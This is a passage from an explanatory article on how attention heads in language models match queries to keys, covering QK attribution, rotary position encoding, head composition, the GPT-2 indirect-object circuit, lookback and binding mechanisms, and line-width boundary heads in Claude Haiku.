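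*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights instead of the activations. It writes each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model as a sum of rank-1 pieces, trained so that only a few are needed for any given input. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. One such pair detects "it" together with certain linking verbs, such as "is". The method needs no autoencoder, and its results also show that the score comes from pairwise interactions.

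No way of splitting up a score fully explains the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, scores before the softmax cannot show which key gets the most weight. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they still have to search the lists by hand to find what kept the other positions' scores low.

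### Several reasons to attend to one name

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown that information passed from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why heads attended there. QK attribution showed that these heads combined two criteria, one that raised the score of any name and another that raised the score of names of aunts and uncles.

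To test this, the researchers chose the heads that did most to carry "Sally" forward, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the full vector, so the name remained available for copying. After this change, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The general preference for names was therefore not enough to sustain the induction.

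The researchers had to alter so many heads partly because other heads seem to compensate by attending to "Sally" when the altered ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many.

In the preparatory step, the heads that attended from the first "Sally" to "Aunt" mainly matched a "first name" feature in the query with a "title preceding a name" feature in the key, which is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". In the standard account of induction, this step instead uses a previous-token head, which attends one position back whatever token is there. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which probably matters when a text contains several titles and names.

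A second prompt replaced "Sally" with "Mary Sue" and ended in "Aunt Mary", and the model completed it with "Sue". Two matches contributed independently. "Mary" in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" matched the same feature on the other side. The cross terms were weak. With invented numbers, the contributions to the score would look like this:

| Feature in the query | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
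|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

A rank-1 circuit reads one direction on each side, so it could only produce a table whose second row is a multiple of the first. This table's second row is not, so the interaction has rank at least 2.

The two matches add in the score, but softmax exponentiates scores, so their effects on the weights multiply. Compared with a position that scores 0, a token with only the first match gets about 20 times the weight, a token with only the second gets about 7 times, and "Sue", with both, gets about 148 times. If the text also mentioned a Mary Jones who was not an aunt, "Jones" would receive some attention, but much less than "Sue". The head behaves almost as if it required both matches, although the formula doesn't require either one.

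Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. Several other pairs contributed, including the query-side bias paired with general name features in the key. That pair suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

### Matching on "correct answer"

A head can also match on a judgement that the model made earlier in its computation. Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". In the heads that carried this letter forward, the key-side feature was "correct answer", which was active on the tokens of option B. It interacted with the query-side bias and with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model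 is about to choose one.

The researchers tested this by reducing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to option A or option C. The model's answer switched to the option that received the feature. This is strong evidence that the feature helps determine the choice, but it doesn't explain how the model computed that 1945 was correct. The feature seemed to come from a combination of "1945" and "end of World War II" features, but the autoencoder's errors obscured the rest of the computation.

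The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* disputes this kind of account for the Llama 3 models. It tests prompts with the question first and prompts with the options first. Options-first prompts are a real difficulty for the account because a model that reads from left to right computes the vectors at the options before it reaches the question, so those vectors cannot encode which option is correct. The post concedes that a "correct answer" mechanism might work indirectly or share heads with the mechanism for options-first prompts, in which case the analysis would have missed it. Models may well use different matches for the two formats.

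Other feature pairs can override the match. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes prompts in which a pair of features unrelated to correctness lowered scores in the same heads. The pair's strength was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The positive interaction with "correct answer" remained, but the correct and incorrect options received similar scores, and an incorrect one often scored higher. This could not happen in a strict lookup, which would return a record that fits the query whatever else was true of it.

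### Isolating one match at a time

QK attribution depends on the autoencoder's features, their labels and its errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues do without an autoencoder in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML, 2026). They choose a property in advance and compare keys that match the query on that property with keys that do not.

For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches on the property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The matrix $q k^T$ contains the product of every entry of the query with every entry of the key. Averaging these matrices over many examples and subtracting gives the contrastive covariance

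$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^T\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^T\right]$$

Anything the same in both conditions cancels, so what remains is due to the chosen property. A singular value decomposition then breaks $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. The estimated rank of the match is the number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size.

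Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads trained on an artificial task. Each of 16 positions held two hidden codes and one of ten labels. The query held the two codes from one position, and the head had to return that position's label. The researchers had designed the codes, so they knew how many dimensions each had. The method recovered these numbers correctly as long as the two codes together fitted into the head's 8 or 16 dimensions. When they did not fit, the head packed them into shared directions, and the estimates became unreliable.

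They then applied the method to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. One test used heads that pick out the members of a category from a list, with fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries as the categories. The match for each category had rank 1, so one direction in the queries and one in the keys captured "fruit", for example. Queries and keys were separated along one axis, but the categories were arranged the same way in both groups.

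To check that these directions mattered, the researchers swapped keys' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space, for example those of a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved to the item from the wrong category, while swapping five random dimensions had a much smaller effect. Some attention did not move, so the heads also used something the method had not captured.

The second test concerned binding, the way a model keeps track of which things belong together. A prompt listed nine objects and the box that each was in, then asked, for example, which box the jam was in. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Lee and colleagues looked for two kinds of match in these heads:

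- **By order.** If the jam was in the second pair, the box in the second pair gets a high score. This match usually had rank 2 or 3.
- **By identity.** The box label gets a high score because it carries the information that the jam is in that box. This match usually had rank 9 or 10.

Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect. A head can therefore use the order and identity components at the same time to find the right box, but the two can disagree. In one example, the order component gave some score to one wrong box and the identity component gave some to another. These errors are easy to miss in the final attention weights.

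The main limitation is that someone has to know what to look for. The method can show that a head matches on order, but it cannot list everything the head matches on, and in the same example it left part of the scores unexplained. A property that makes sense to a person may also not be the unit the head uses. In the artificial task, heads with enough room split each code into separate one-dimensional matches.

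W can connect any two directions, including opposites, so a query and a key can match without the tokens being similar. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that gives its highest scores to cities outside the query's country. Its query for a country points away from the keys of that country's own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relation.

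### Matching by position

Some heads attend to a position because of its distance from the current token. Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of the 2017 transformer's position code. RoPE changes the attention score without modifying the residual stream.

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The speed of rotation differs from pair to pair. In the standard version, pair $m$ turns by $g_m = 10{,}000^{-2(m-1)/d_k}$ radians per token, so the first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the last by only about a ten-thousandth of that. The score becomes

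$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \left\|q_i^{(m)}\right\| \left\|k_j^{(m)}\right\| \cos\big((i-j)\,g_m + \varphi_m\big)$$

where $\varphi_m$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The absolute positions have dropped out, and only the distance $i-j$ remains.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) works out how this gives a head a simple way to attend to the previous token. Suppose the head's query and key are each the same at every position, with $\varphi_m = -g_m$. The cosine is then $\cos((i-j-1)\,g_m)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $j = i-1$, whatever the tokens are.

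With only the fastest pair, though, the head would nearly confuse some positions. Six tokens before the previous one, the arrow has turned by 6 radians, almost a full circle (6.28), and the cosine is back up to 0.96. Longer queries and keys magnify the small remaining difference. Using several speeds also helps, because the pairs complete a full circle at different distances. In a head with 256-entry keys, the second pair turns by 0.93 radians per token, so its cosine at the same position is only 0.77.

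Barbero and colleagues prove that a single head without positional information cannot reliably attend to the previous token. If a text begins with the same token twice, the two copies have identical keys in the first layer, so neither can get more than half of the weight. Later layers might work out positions from what earlier heads have written, but that cannot explain the previous-token head in Gemma 7B's first layer.

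Their results also contradict a common explanation that RoPE is useful because it makes attention fade with distance. For any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance, and for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance. Scores do tend to fade with distance if the query and key start out aligned.

### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

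To see how a trained model uses the different speeds, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each arrow in Gemma 7B's queries and keys on ten quotations from Shakespeare. A pair with short arrows can add only a little to a score. In every layer, the slowest pairs had the longest arrows on average. The fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers, where a few heads relied on them heavily. Two heads stood out in the first layer, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous one. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern.

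This division makes sense because fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions sharply but change too much from one token to the next to carry much information about meaning. Slow pairs give almost the same result at a distance of 5 tokens or 500, so they can still match on content when the tokens are far apart.

A head can use both fast and slow pairs. One head in Gemma 7B attends from a token to the one immediately before it if that earlier token is an apostrophe, as when "m" follows the apostrophe in "I'm". The fast pairs let the head pick out the previous token. If that token is not an apostrophe, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, which Barbero and colleagues believe is due to a slow pair.

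Even the slowest standard pair makes about two full turns over a distance of 128,000 tokens, so a match on content could become a mismatch. Llama 3 uses 500,000 instead of 10,000 in the formula, which reduces the rotation over that distance to about a quarter of a radian. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why the larger number helps with long texts. They also prove that if a head has only a single pair, its match on content must fail in some sufficiently long text.

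They also trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch without rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. If slow pairs are used for content, this should do no harm. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.463 to 4.441, and was practically unchanged on a second dataset. Removing all rotation raised it to 4.859 on Wikipedia. The lack of harm fits the proposal that slow pairs are used for content, but the improvement is too small to prove much, and the models read at most 8,000 tokens, too few to test the prediction about long texts.

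### What "match" means

Rotation also changes the decomposition into feature pairs. If $R^{\,j-i}$ is the combined rotation for two positions, the contribution of query feature $f$ and key feature $g$ is

$$\frac{a_f(i)\, a_g(j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; u_f^T\, W_Q^T\, R^{\,j-i}\, W_K\, u_g$$

The same two features can therefore raise the score at one distance and lower it at another, as the apostrophe head requires. The term that pairs the bias with itself now depends on distance too, so it no longer cancels in the softmax. In a pure previous-token head, this term outweighs the rest.

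A match is thus a high value of a learned bilinear function, meaning that the score is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and vice versa. The function adds up agreements in content, mismatches, preferred distances and general preferences for certain tokens. The first claim of the lookup picture holds only if "match" covers all of these. "Sue" can score highest because it followed "Mary", because it is an aunt's name or because the head gives names high scores in general, and we cannot tell which from the attention weight alone.

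## How earlier heads prepare what later heads search for

Many keys contain information that does not come from the token itself. "Sue" could match on "token after 'Mary'" only because an earlier part of the model had written that fact into the residual stream at "Sue". A transformer therefore builds its database during the same computation that searches it. Elhage and colleagues call it composition when one attention head writes information that a later head uses in its query, key or value.

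### Three kinds of composition

Let A be an attention head and B a head in a later layer, with $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for each head. At position $j$, head A attends to position $m$ and adds $W_{OV}^{A} x_m$ to the residual stream. Head B can use this addition in three ways.

| Composition | Where the addition ends up | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Query | In B's query, when B runs at $j$ | $(W_{QK}^{B})^T W_{OV}^{A}$ |
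| Key | In B's key for position $j$ | $W_{QK}^{B} W_{OV}^{A}$ |
| Value | In the value B takes from position $j$ | $W_{OV}^{B} W_{OV}^{A}$ |

The products follow from the formula for the attention score. If B runs at a later position $i$, the addition to the key at $j$ contributes $x_i^T W_{QK}^{B} W_{OV}^{A} x_m$ to the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$), so B can attend to $j$ because of something that was originally at $m$. Induction heads depend on this key composition, with a previous-token head as A.

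To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues compare the size of the product with the sizes of its two factors. For key composition the measure is

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{B} W_{OV}^{A}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{B}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{A}\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is zero if A writes only in directions that B's keys ignore, and it can never exceed 1. Two matrices with unrelated orientations in a 512-dimensional stream would still give about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04, so the researchers subtract the value for random matrices of the same shapes. The measure uses only the weights, which means that it shows what one head could pass to another and not what it does pass on a given text.

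In a two-layer model without MLPs, the original diagram of these values showed almost nothing except key composition between the induction heads and one previous-token head. The researchers later found a bug in their software. The corrected diagram kept that connection but added others, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Value composition differs from the other two because it does not change where B attends. If we hold the attention patterns fixed, the information that travels from $m$ through both heads to $i$ is

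$$\sum_m \Big(\sum_{j} a^{B}_{ij}\, a^{A}_{jm}\Big)\, W_{OV}^{B} W_{OV}^{A}\, x_m$$

This has the same form as the output of a single head, with the inner sum as its attention weights and the product of the two OV circuits as its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Two heads that each put 0.9 of their weight on the previous token form a virtual head that puts at least 0.81 on the token two back. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide that attention pattern.

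A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 9,504 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers. But in the two-layer model, removing all paths through two heads while keeping the attention patterns fixed made predictions only slightly worse. The researchers guessed that virtual heads would matter more in larger models.

### Finding the indirect object

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, contains a circuit that uses all three kinds of composition. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model finishes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. The model is very small by current standards, but few later studies have followed a task through so many heads.

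One could solve the task by collecting the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does roughly this, using 26 heads in seven classes.

| Heads | Run at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Record that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
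| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Record the same information by another route |
| Inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Carry this information into later queries |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement affected only the paths from that head to a chosen later component that didn't pass through another attention head. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head had been sending that component information that helped the model predict "Mary".

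Wang and colleagues patched the paths that lead straight to the output and found three name movers, which gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy, they put the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and converted the results into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two negative name movers, which attend in the same way but write the opposite, making the correct answer less likely. They speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

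The name movers' preference for "Mary" over "John" must come from the query. The key at "Mary" cannot explain it, because only "When" comes before "Mary" in this sentence and the vector there therefore contains nothing about who will give a drink to whom. Researchers used path patching to trace the useful part of the query to four inhibition heads. Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". This is an example of query composition, since the inhibition heads add something to the stream at "to" that lowers the name movers' scores for "John".

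The inhibition heads send two signals. One carries the name itself and lowers attention to "John" wherever it occurs. The other carries the position of the first "John" and lowers attention to that position, whatever name is there. The position signal had the larger effect, and together the signals accounted for the whole average difference in attention between the two names.

The inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so they must get the position from elsewhere. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads have already written it at the second "John", and the inhibition heads pass it on through value composition. Changing the position information in those earlier heads' outputs did at least 88% as much damage as patching the inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. Induction heads would usually predict "went" here, but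 their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John".

### How complete the circuit is

On 100,000 examples from 15 sentence templates, the full model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. A lead of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is only about 80%, perhaps because a correct answer there has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

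Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar, but removes the information about which name is repeated. The lead fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone retained 87% of the model's performance.

That figure is weaker support than it looks, because a smaller circuit without the negative name movers and eight backup heads (which take over when the name movers are missing) came within 0.1 of the full model. A better test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left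 the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original lead. The model must therefore have other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two parts of the sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs running without studying them, and the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first were removed.

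### Before or after "and"

The circuit did not show what the position signal encodes. It could encode the first "John"'s place in the text, its distance from the second "John", or something else that coincides with these in the templates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on the combined output of all heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. They then removed, one at a time, the features of one of the layers with induction heads while the model did the task.

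The three features that clearly mattered were all active on repeated names, but they differed in whether the name had earlier appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the model records the first "John" as the name after "and", rather than as the fourth word or the second name, so the name movers should attend more to the other name.

Two patching tests, which do not depend on the autoencoder, support this. In the first, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from very different sentences. Those sentences used other names and had extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The correct name kept 93% of its normal lead, on a scale where removing the outputs counts as zero. In the second test, the sentências differed only in using "alongside"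 instead of "and", and just 43% of the lead remained.

So the signal cannot just be "the second name in the sentence", because changing "and" to "alongside" doesn't change the order of the names. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends only on which side of "and" the name is on. That is a little too strong given the remaining 43%, since "alongside" may partly work like "and", or the model may use a second, weaker cue. Either way, this address works for the templates because they all join two names in the opening clause, but someone designing a database of people would not choose it.

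### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Wang and colleagues described the heads they studied as communicating by pointers, because these heads pass on where something is without copying it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more elaborate version of this in much larger models. They gave the models short stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. The main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

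In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds some useful content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token that will need the payload. A head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, matches it with a key made from the address, and retrieves the payload.

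An induction head is simpler because the second occurrence of a token already contains the token needed for the query. In a lookback, earlier heads have to deliver matching information to both the attending position and the attended position. This suits a model that processes a story before the question, because it can store addresses next to anything that might matter and create the pointers later.

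In these stories, the models used two lookbacks in a row. At the word "coffee", the stream holds ordering marks for the character and the container, roughly "second character" and "second object", together with "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the first lookback uses their ordering marks to retrieve "second drink". The second lookback uses "second drink" as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

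One experiment separated the pointer from the answer. The original story's answer was "coffee", the second drink. In another story, the characters and containers came in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from the second story into the first, one layer at a time:

- Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector contained "first drink", and in the original story the first drink was beer.
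- After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the vector contained the word itself.

The second lookback therefore happens between layers 52 and 56. If the model had copied the answer forward directly, "beer" would have been very unlikely.

A further test used stories that state whether one character can see what the other does. The researchers copied vectors from a version in which the character could see into a version in which she could not. Copying only the vectors for the sentence about seeing worked up to layer 23, and copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, the intervention worked only when they copied both. This would be expected if the address and the pointer have to agree before the model can retrieve anything. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not establish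 exactly what this lookback retrieves.

### Three ways to find a partner

Two characters are an easy case, since one is always first and the other last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that ordering marks were not enough. Consider "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam. Who loves jam?" The model has to retrieve a name bound to "jam", and the pointer at the end of the question could take three forms:

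- A positional pointer says "second pair", and a head finds the name in that pair.
- A lexical pointer says "jam", and a head finds the token that has "jam" recorded as its partner.
- A reflexive pointer identifies "Bob" directly, and a head finds the token it came from.

The lexical form cannot work for this question, because "Bob" comes before "jam" and a model that reads from left to right cannot write "jam" into the vector at "Bob". The model can use the reflexive form, although this seems circular because it would need to know the answer in order to look it up. It can write a pointer to "Bob" into the vector at the first "jam", then copy that pointer to the "jam" in the question and on to the last token, where a later head uses it to find "Bob". The lexical form works well for "What does Bob love?", since the vector at "jam" can contain "Bob".

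To tell the three apart, the researchers built pairs of texts in which each pointer leads to a different answer. In one pair, the original text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The second text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the run on the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

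| What the copied vector contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| "Second pair" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

"Pie" is ambiguous because the copied vector might already have contained the answer. To check, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the original text. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer produced the second text's answer, so the vector had contained a pointer to the answer, with nothing to point to in the original text. Copying one layer later did produce "cod", which shows that the model can name something missing from the text.

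Gur-Arieh and colleagues revealed the extra step that the reflexive pointer needs by blocking attention between particular tokens. In a task about objects in boxes, they asked what was in a given box. When they stopped the box's name in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6%. A lexical pointer can come straight from the question, so for questions that the model could answer with one, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the corresponding token from attending to any of the listed items.

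### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the experiment on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of the models on ten tasks, including ones about musicians and their instruments, drivers and their destinations, and variables in a Python program. The pattern was much the same across models and tasks.

With 20 groups in the list, the positional pointer almost completely determined the answer if it pointed to the first or last group. If it pointed to a group in the middle, it determined only about 20% of answers, and in many of the other cases the model named something from a group close to that one. In the middle of the list, the models relied mostly on the other two pointers. They used mainly the reflexive pointer when the answer came first in its group, mainly the lexical pointer when it came last, and both when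 it was in between.

Position became less reliable for middle groups as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20. To control for text length, they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all the texts were equally long. The results hardly changed, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. A simple classifier trained on the stream's vectors at each group's tokens could easily recognise the first and last groups, but it increasingly confused the middle groups as the list grew.

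To test whether the three pointers are enough to explain the behaviour, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a small formula for the score of the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of exactly one group, while the positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$. They fitted the weights on patched runs of the smallest Gemma model and tested the formula on held-out combinations of groups. The scores below measure how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's, where 1 means identical.

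| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

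An exact positional pointer does worse than treating all groups as equally likely because it puts all its probability on one group, which is often slightly off. The paper's main comparison is between this exact version, which averages 0.44, and the full formula, which averages 0.95. More than half of that gain comes from letting the positional pointer spread over nearby groups, so the rows that remove the other two pointers one at a time are better evidence for them.

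These figures come from runs in which the researchers forced the pointers to disagree. In ordinary text all three pointers indicate the same place, and when the researchers made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated. The earlier results from two-character stories also fit this account, because every position in those stories is first or last, where the positional pointer is most reliable. Lee and colleagues, using a different method, also found that heads match a box by order and by identity at once.

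In all of these cases, heads at the end of the text finish by attending to an earlier token and retrieving the information there. The lookup picture describes this last step well but leaves out most of the computation. Earlier layers produce the useful parts of the query, and often of the key, and the query can combine several addresses of different quality. When an address is imprecise, the model may wrongly return a neighbouring group's answer, where a strict lookup would find nothing.

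Long texts seem to make such errors more likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread the groups out with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical pointer weakened and the model relied more on position. But positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

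## Heads that compare instead of retrieve

The heads described so far retrieve something the model then uses, such as a name or the contents of a box. Some other heads compare something at the current position with something at an earlier one. The useful result is whether the head attends to the earlier position, and the attention weight carries that result to later layers. The best-studied example is a group of heads that help a model detect when a line of text is full.

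### Counting the characters in a line

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline when the next word would not fit. People can see whether a word fits, but a model receives only a list of tokens, which don't show how many characters each one contains. It has to count the characters since the last newline, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

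Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 does this. One of their texts wraps at 50 characters and breaks off after "element with atomic number 13, also called", with eight characters left on the line. The continuation "aluminum." needs ten, including the space, so the model predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model placed newlines correctly with high probability by the third line.

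Heads in the first two layers build up the count from the lengths of the tokens. After that, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the vector's entries, fitted to predict the count) reads the count accurately, with an R² of 0.985. The average vectors for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Ten features cover this curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

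Two interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Removing the count's dimensions from one early layer hurt the model's predictions much more where the next token was a newline than elsewhere. In the aluminum text, the researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

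### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token carries a similar code for the width of the line it ends. In the residual stream, the codes for a count and a width are most alike when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, whose query and key matrices align the two codes so that their similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern. A boundary head therefore attends to an earlier newline when the current line is nearly as long as the line that ended there.

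A two-dimensional version shows how a rotation can compare two numbers. Suppose an arrow at an angle of $2c$ degrees represents a count of $c$ characters, and an arrow at $2w$ degrees represents a width of $w$. The widest line, at 150 characters, reaches 300 degrees, so no two widths share an angle. The head turns the count's arrow by another 10 degrees, which is worth 5 characters, and takes the dot product:

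$$s = \begin{pmatrix}\cos 2^\circ(c+5)\\ \sin 2^\circ(c+5)\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\cos 2^\circ w\\ \sin 2^\circ w\end{pmatrix} = \cos\big(2^\circ\,(w-c-5)\big)$$

The score peaks at 1 when 5 characters remain and falls to zero when 50 remain. It depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so the same head works for lines of 60 and 140 characters. RoPE uses the same arithmetic when a head attends to the previous token, but the model's designers chose its angles, which represent distances in tokens. A boundary head learns both its angles and its rotation during training, and they measure characters.

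A single circle gives a broad peak, and extra dimensions can sharpen it. In an idealised six-dimensional code, each number has a position on each of three circles, and one character moves that position by 2, 4 and 6 degrees respectively. The score is the average of three cosines, one for each circle.

| Characters remaining | Score with one circle | Score with three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
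| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| 65 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

With three circles, the score falls quickly on either side of the peak but rises again further away, from −0.33 at 50 characters to 0 at 65. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Haiku and showed that they arise whenever many ordered values are represented in a few dimensions. The ripples do little harm in a boundary head because softmax amplifies the difference between the main peak and the smaller ones.

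Haiku's curve is only roughly a set of circles. Circles explain up to 10% less of the variance than the best-fitting directions do with the same number of dimensions. The resemblance matters because a rotation matrix can move every point on a circle forward by the same amount. No matrix can do this for most other curves, so a head could not apply the same offset at every width.

### Why one dimension or one head is not enough

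Suppose the model instead stored each number as a distance along one direction. The head could then only multiply the two numbers. At 55 characters into a line of 60, the product is 3,300. At 55 characters into a line of 100, it is 5,500, so the head would wrongly attend more strongly even though 45 characters are still free.

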